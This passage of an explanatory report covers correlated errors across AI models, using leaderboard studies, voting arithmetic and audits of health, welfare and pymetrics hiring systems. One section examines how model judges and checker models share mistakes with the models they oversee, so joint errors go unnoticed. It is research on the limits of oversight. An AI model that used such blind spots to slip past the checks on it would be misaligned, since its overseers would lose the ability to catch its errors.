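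The companies updated their systems over these years, but the updates did little for the people whom every system failed. Toups and colleagues looked at each time a system became at least half a percentage point more accurate in a year. On average, both competitors had also made 27% of the system's earlier mistakes, but only 10% of the mistakes it corrected. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and none of them were mistakes that both competitors had made.

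This could happen if the companies were all working on the same weaknesses and neglecting the rest. But it could also happen if the cases that every system failed were harder or had wrong labels, since a better system can't fix a wrong label.

Toups and colleagues also compared skin-disease models with dermatologists. The models were more likely to be all correct or all wrong on images of darker skin. The dermatologists agreed with one another even more than the models did, but to the same extent for every skin tone.

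### Picking the same wrong option

Multiple-choice tests can also show whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used stored answers from two leaderboards. On the one run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, and the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

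After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often. For two HELM models from different companies, a regression predicts 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

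Brand names don't always show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but this level of agreement is hard to explain without some connection.

To see what such overlap could mean for job applicants, the researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of them. If each firm had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, and if all had used the same model, it would have been 75%. Some of the résumés may have been a poor fit for the job, so the 20% does not measure how often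 applicants were mistakenly rejected.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms competing to fill one post each, and the results mostly fitted the market theory described earlier. When all firms shared a model, applicants who found work got employers they liked better, but the firms hired weaker people. Firms did best when they used each AI company's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate. The latest models in the simulation dated from 2024.

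### A measure that uses the models' confidence

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just the option it picks. Suppose each model drew its answer at random according to those probabilities. For a set of questions $D$, the observed agreement is the average chance that the two draws match:

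$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and suppose each question has $m$ options. Two unrelated models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

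$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and assign 100% probability to every answer they choose. They are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12. If they pick the same wrong option on 8 of those 12, CAPA is 0.42. If they never pick the same wrong option, it is 0.19. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it is 0.5 in both cases.

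Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. Many of the models they tested came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 generation, which is now old.

### Forecasts, law and tutoring

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single source.

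The correlation doesn't justify that conclusion, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The outcome is therefore part of every model's error. Suppose two models make forecasts that have nothing to do with each other or with events, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each model's forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is

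$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04} = 0.86$$

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance may inflate this figure on questions that few models missed. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, questions missed by only two models would average 67% even if both picked at random among the wrong options.

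Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the groups reflected accuracy more than which company made the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in any of these comparisons, from mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnosed why pupils went wrong in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that two human raters settled on. Gemini 3.6 Flash, with the maximum amount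 of reasoning, agreed no more closely with the human labels.

The models tended to diagnose a gap in mathematical understanding too often, so they shared at least one bias that the human raters didn't have. But the human labels are open to dispute, since the raters' agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. The researchers also gave every model the same codebook and 17 worked examples, which may have pushed all of them towards one reading.

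### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

Some recorded errors are mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions out of 100 and two models answer both correctly. The models are then recorded as choosing the same wrong option on both questions. These 2 questions make up 5% of the recorded errors of a model that misses 38 others, but 40% for a model that misses only 3 others. Faulty keys can therefore make models look more alike as they improve, even if their real mistakes are unrelated. This could account for some of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found.

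Manrique and colleagues inspected the questions that almost every model missed. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others depended on a document that the models didn't have, or on a court ruling too recent for their training data. But faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that removing the suspect answers made little difference. Errors had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

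Tempting options are a bigger problem for the comparison with random choice. Suppose 80% of the models that miss a four-option question choose the same wrong option, and 10% choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models that both miss the question will then agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), more than the 60% on HELM. So Kim and colleagues' figures show that many models choose the same wrong options, but not that the models have a common origin. An option can be tempting because the models learned the same misconception or because the question's author wrote a convincing wrong answer.

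Models also have biases unrelated to a question's content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 16% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions where D was right 25% of the time. The model still avoided D when Ding reordered the options. If two models avoid D, their wrong answers will coincide more often.

To allow for this, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, so that each model kept its own mix of letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%), compared with 31% after shuffling. The figures were 71% and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus difference could be due to chance because it is based on only 12 questions. The test rules out letter habits as the whole explanation. It does not rule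 out tempting wrong options, because shuffling also separates each answer from its question, and it does not rule out errors in the answer key. On one question, every model answered D but the answer key listed B.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much less. The study looked for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what each model's overall skill and each question's difficulty would explain. Such groups should exist if some models lack a piece of knowledge that several questions require. In the answers of 24 models to 500 questions, the strongest pattern grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer. It came largely from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

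Ali then rotated the options, so that the right answer appeared once at each letter, and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right all four times. Only a marginal excess remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of near-identical releases. However, the test has limited power, and in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the main one only about a fifth of the time. It also ignores which wrong option a model chose, so it can't confirm or refute Kim and colleagues' findings on that point.

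### How much can difficulty explain?

Models that share nothing still tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a fair baseline should allow for difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried this on data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. One of the three, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the earlier paper. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

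$$P_{ij} = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The researchers estimated these numbers from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones, and checked whether the differences were correlated between models. When they assumed that all items were equally easy, most pairs of models had clearly correlated differences. When they let $d_i$ vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

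The shared errors may still be real. The formula estimates difficulty from the models' own errors, so a gap in every model's training data would look like difficulty.

Jo and colleagues showed that whether models' errors look related can depend on which other models are included in the analysis. They trained 40 random forests, which each combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Analysed on their own, the forests seemed to have unrelated errors. Their similarity became visible when the researchers added 17 models of other types and 25 artificial ones with random errors. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on the HELM benchmark when the analysis included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

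The paper concludes that some of the shared error among the Hugging Face models is real. When the formula allowed for two kinds of ability, the models split into two clusters, which matched who had built the models better than what the models were good at. The paper could not establish whether the shared error is also real for the HELM models, which may all come from similar training methods.

Judging difficulty by people's answers avoids this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with answers from 100 people for each case. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset. Kohli sorted the cases into three groups by how much the people had disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group, which left only the correlation due to differences in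 difficulty between the groups. That correlation was 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the original 0.39.

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the cases, and about half of their wrong answers there were "contradiction", although that was the right answer to only 16.5% of the questions. This is fairly good evidence that the models share a bias toward that answer. It isn't conclusive, because different cases may be hard for models than for people, and because the "right" answer to a disputed case is just the majority view.

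### What a vote among models is worth

Correlated errors make a majority vote among models less useful, as they do in N-version programming. Averaging $k$ judgments whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

For Kohli's nine models, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. Kohli estimates that a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the nine had erred independently, but it was right only 72% of the time.

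In Kohli's tests and in the one on Colombian law, the vote did no better than the best single model, or barely better:

| Study and task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

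Comparing the vote with the best single model is a demanding test, since a user may not know in advance which model will be best. On Colombian law, the models scored 75% on average, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user without the answer key couldn't have known which one.

A panel can outperform all of its members even when their errors overlap heavily. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data for online shops, combined 21 judges, each a model with a particular prompt. By the same formula, their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed every judge. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt within the same family.

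Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker check. Ding asked GPT-4.1 each science question 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

Voting itself produces much of this agreement. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a certain wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one. In 50 independent draws, the wrong answer will get a majority about 90% of the time, and more draws make a wrong majority even more likely. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of Ding's data this explains. They used some runs to estimate how likely GPT-4.1 was to give each answer to each question, then simulated independent votes to predict the remaining runs.

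These simulated votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in the science questions, and 59% to 78% in a set of competition maths problems. In five open-weight models, which anyone can download, they reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues don't establish why a model prefers a wrong answer, so the cause could still be a misconception that other models share.

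### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the judge would have given the same answer on 55 of those and on 15 of the other 40. If the judge accepts only the answers it would have given, it will give the model a score of 70 instead of 60. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers they didn't know.

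Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the written answers of 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the Llama model scored higher (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Many leaderboards try to avoid favouritism by not letting a model grade itself, but this isn't enough if the judge shares mistakes with some of the other models.

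In a related experiment, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models made different mistakes.

### Can a second model serve as an independent check?

A company might check one model's output with a model from a different developer, hoping the two will make different mistakes. To test this idea, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true. They trained two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its activations, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false statement.

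With one kind of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both models accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether its models come from different families. On average, disagreement between the two models exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

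Reading the models' activations instead of their written answers cut joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the readings were more accurate, and the errors were at least as correlated as before.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed only 5% to 39% of the classifiers' shared errors.

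Agreement between models is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, solve the same problems separately. All four gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of 500 maths problems, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a set of broad multiple-choice questions.

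Liu's explanation is that models' wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ. Let $s$ be the chance that a model that gets a problem wrong gives the most common wrong answer. If all four models fail on the same 20% of problems, they all give that answer on $0.2 \times s^4$ of all problems. This is 13% if $s$ is 0.9, but only 0.002% if $s$ is 0.1. On 30 competition problems, a vote among the four models chose the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a vote among 12 answers from one model. The difference is only six problems, but Liu also found smaller gains on the larger sets.

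Screening decisions are closer to the multiple-choice questions than to the maths, because a yes-or-no decision can be wrong in only one way. Suppose the insurer adds a second screener to check the first. Each misjudges 20% of applicants, and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, as in Gorbett and colleagues' mixed pairs. The screeners disagree on 24% of applicants, and a recruiter can review those cases. Where they agree, they are wrong 11% of the time, which is better than a single screener's 20% but nearly twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Both screeners misjudge the same 8% of applicants, and the insurer would find those mistakes only by having people review some of the cases on which the screeners agree.

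## Records of systems used on real people

To learn how a system affects people, researchers need more than benchmark results. They need records of the decisions it made in use and enough facts about the people to judge those decisions. Companies and governments rarely release both, but researchers and journalists have obtained some records from health care, welfare and hiring.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

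Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. They choose the patients partly with commercial software that assigns risk scores. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

The researchers compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital with the patients' medical records. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

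The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. But because of unequal access to care, less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not expose this problem, because the cost records are accurate. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses, which the algorithm was not designed to predict.

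In a simulation to estimate the size of the effect, sicker Black patients replaced healthier white ones in the programme until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients in the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. None of this required data on more Black patients. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reports that a balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to tell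 which of three targets was least biased.

A hospital can also use an inaccurate system without noticing. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see one alert at a time, so they can't easily notice such a pattern. Because so many hospitals had the same model, if it missed a patient at one, it might have missed the same patient at another.

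### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

The health algorithm's makers had apparently not looked for the bias that researchers found, but the city of Amsterdam looked for bias in its welfare model and tried to remove it before using the model. The main account is *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), which MIT Technology Review published after a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

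The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to score welfare applications and pick out those caseworkers should investigate. It trained the model on past investigations and left out sex, nationality and age. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The city's engineers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others, and the gap shrank.

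The city then tried the corrected model on real applications. In this pilot the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and also women. It was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city ended the project.

A correction can fail like this when new applicants differ from the people in the past cases. Suppose a model flags half of the honest applicants who recently moved house, half of those with missing paperwork, and no others, and nobody has both. Among honest non-Dutch applicants in the past cases, 40% had moved and 20% had missing paperwork. Among honest Dutch applicants, 20% had moved and 40% had missing paperwork. The model wrongly flags 30% of each group. If only 20% of the honest non-Dutch applicants in the pilot have moved and the other shares stay the same, the model wrongly flags 20% of them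 and still flags 30% of the honest Dutch applicants.

It is unclear whether this happened in Amsterdam. A short pilot also wrongly flags only a few people in each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Either way, a fair result on past investigations was poor evidence of how the model would treat new applicants. This problem is probably common when the past cases are people officials had already chosen to investigate.

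### How pymetrics tested its models

The hiring vendor pymetrics also tried to remove bias before release. Its models score applicants on how they play online games, and each model learns to tell an employer's current staff from random players. In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues inspected the company's code to see whether pymetrics tested for adverse impact as it claimed (*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*).

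Pymetrics kept a separate set of players whose race and sex it knew. It ran each new model on these players and compared the groups' pass rates. If the lowest rate was less than four-fifths of the highest, the company trained the model again, and if no version passed, it released none. The company did not use race or sex to train the models. Two data scientists had to complete a checklist before a model went into use.

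The auditors found that the code did all this correctly. They also fed it deliberately biased data to try to get an unfair model past the test, but could not. Pymetrics paid for the audit, but it paid in advance, and the auditors could publish whatever they found. They did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for a job.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of how the models treated actual applicants. The records cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022.

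### Gaps that pooling hides

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90 (52.5/58.3), above the benchmark of 0.8. Pymetrics's researchers had earlier averaged the impact ratios of its separate models and found no gap that would prompt legal scrutiny.

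US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, however, and a pooled or average ratio can look good even when some positions have large gaps. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
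| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 175 of 300 (58%) | 0.97 |

The finance job has a large gap, but it almost disappears in the pooled figures. This is partly because the warehouse job has no gap, and partly because two-thirds of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends more people of both races.

Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact on Black applicants in each of the 772 positions with enough data on race, and found it in 82 (10.6%). With so many tests, some positions would fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, the count is 136 (17.6%).

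Those 82 positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. If both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group in the flagged positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The Asian figure is larger because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications as Black applicants.

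The share of applications exceeds the share of positions partly because gaps are easier to detect in large positions. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 22 of 50 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.73, but the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.60-0.44}{\sqrt{0.547\times 0.453\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}} = 1.86$$

which is below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, it would be 2.62, and the position would count. Some smaller positions with equally large gaps are therefore missing from the 82.

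Grouping the positions by occupation hides most of the adverse impact too:

| Occupation group | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 2 |

Only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8 as a group, and it has just eight positions.

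Differences by sex alone were much rarer. After the correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Comparisons by race and sex together are stricter than those by race alone, because each group is compared with the most selected combination of race and sex.

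In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the study's researchers, the economist Sarah Bana describes a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says they found roughly this pattern. Large reversals of this kind seem to be uncommon, since only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. More often, pooling probably mixed positions with large gaps and positions with small ones.

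### Why did the models pass before release?

Every model was supposed to pass the four-fifths test before pymetrics released it. Bommasani and colleagues did not see how the company developed each model, so they can't say why some models later showed adverse impact.

Pymetrics may have tested its models on the wrong people. It used players it had set aside, and the people who apply for a particular job in a particular city may play the games differently. The Amsterdam pilot raised the same doubt.

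A model can also pass by luck. Suppose its true pass rates are 50% for white applicants and 39% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78. On a test set with 200 people from each group, it would still score 0.8 or higher about 41% of the time. A larger test set would catch more of these models, but not those whose ratio falls only after release. The company's procedure also included rechecking models on the people who applied, which in principle should have exposed the gaps in large positions.

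Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them pump up a balloon, and she points out that someone near the poverty line sees risk differently. She adds that the employees used as examples of good candidates may not be a diverse group. Both explanations are plausible, but she stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

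### Rejected for every position

People can apply to several employers through pymetrics, and 534,180 people in the records applied for more than one position. Of the 35,712 who applied for exactly four, 10% got no recommendation from the models for any of them. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation for any.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated the independence baseline from the rejection rate of each position a person had applied for. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline at every number of applications. As a rough illustration, suppose every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the records. If the decisions were independent, 3.1% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied for ten. The researchers' baseline is better than this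 estimate because it accounts for some people applying for more selective positions.

A few of these repeated rejections were automatic, because 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model. But few people applied to two employers with the same model, so this explains little of the total. More often, different models used the same information. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, and twelve of the games were the same for every position. Two models may weigh the same results differently, so applicants are certain to get the same score from two employers only if the employers share a model. Lichtenberg (2026) omits this condition in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, writing that applicants to two companies using Pymetrics get the same score twice.

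Applicants might avoid systemic rejection by applying for other jobs. To test this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939 applicants. The least successful of these applicants got recommendations from 52 models, or 11% of them.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They linked each applicant to the models that had assessed them and to any other model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

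The figure of 25 is an average over people with very different prospects. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to the 495 models in random order, the first ten would all reject them about 33% of the time, and the first 25 about 6% of the time. Someone whom most models recommend would need only a few applications. The figure also depends on a strict target, since 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

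### The comparison with 83,000 fictitious applications

Applicants might be rejected by every employer just as often when the employers don't share a vendor. To check, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the study by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from the same person if they matched in name and in the other characteristics the study tested, such as race, sex and membership of certain clubs. They counted no callback as a rejection.

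| Applications sent | Fictitious applicants | No callback from anyone, if independent | No callback from anyone, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Overall, the observed rates did not differ significantly from those expected under independence. The researchers therefore suggest that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics records may be specific to centralised screening by one vendor.

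This comparison is weakened because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally qualified. Real applicants vary in their qualifications, and that alone makes employers' decisions agree more often. About 76% of the fictitious applications got no callback. If every applicant has a 76% chance of rejection by each employer, ten independent employers all reject 6.4% of applicants (0.76¹⁰), as in the table.

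Now suppose half of the applicants are stronger and fail with each employer 61% of the time, while the other half are weaker and fail 91% of the time. The average is still 76%, and the employers still decide separately. But the share who hear from none of the ten is

$$\frac{0.61^{10}+0.91^{10}}{2} = 19.8\%$$

or about three times the independence baseline. This is the same effect that makes unrelated models fail together on hard cases. A study that removes the differences between applicants can't show how much employers would agree about real ones, whatever method of screening they use.

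The two sets of records differ in other ways. Kline and colleagues applied only for entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people worldwide for jobs up to director level. Some of the companies Kline and colleagues tested probably used screening algorithms too, though likely from several vendors. Callbacks were much rarer than pymetrics recommendations, but the baseline already accounts for that.

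The pymetrics records show that people were rejected repeatedly more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent, but not how much of this the shared vendor caused. Following the same applicants through employers that use different vendors would give better evidence. The pymetrics records might also help, since saved game results expire after 330 days. If a person's outcomes agreed much less after they replayed the games, the reuse of old results would be part of the cause.

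Kline and colleagues also found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions they studied, but they compared invented applicants of equal quality, while the pymetrics figure of 10.6% of positions compares everyone who applied. The difference between the two numbers is therefore weak evidence about whether algorithms are more or less biased than recruiters. The adverse impact findings don't depend on this comparison.

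### Missing data and replies to the study

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their results too low, because they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank or test positions where fewer than 30 people answered it. They are right about the number of people affected, but the measured gap in a given position could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

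Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, although more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London. Adverse impact in a British or Indian position is still a difference in outcomes, but the four-fifths rule has no legal force there. Even in the United States, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet it equally well. The researchers had no evidence on either point.

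They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. This matters more for systemic rejection than for adverse impact, which can be calculated from selection rates alone. The 21 people whom the models rejected ten times may have included good candidates as well as people who were poor candidates for all ten positions.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, accepts the adverse impact finding and tells its members to treat bias in hiring tools as an operational risk they must monitor and document.

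The most critical reply is a recruiter's blog post, placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*. It accepts that pooled audits can hide discrimination but objects to claims that AI rejects people everywhere. It notes that 84% of applicants applied for only one position, that 0.02% applied for ten, and that no one in the simulation was rejected by every model. These figures are correct and limit how many people the study can show to be affected, but they don't show that repeated rejection is rare in the wider job market. The records leave out applications to employers that didn't use pymetrics, so someone with one application in the data may have sent fifty elsewhere.

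placementist also argues that the models learn who resembles the existing staff, because the examples of good candidates are whoever holds the job. Wilson and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which employers supplied performance data on these employees and pymetrics used it in training. Even so, a model that compares good employees with random players may learn little about what separates a good employee from a poor one.

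Other summaries overstate the findings. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which the researchers wrote themselves, describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. It also states that the tools increase racial bias, which the study can't establish because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. Recruiters reading résumés might have produced smaller or larger gaps.

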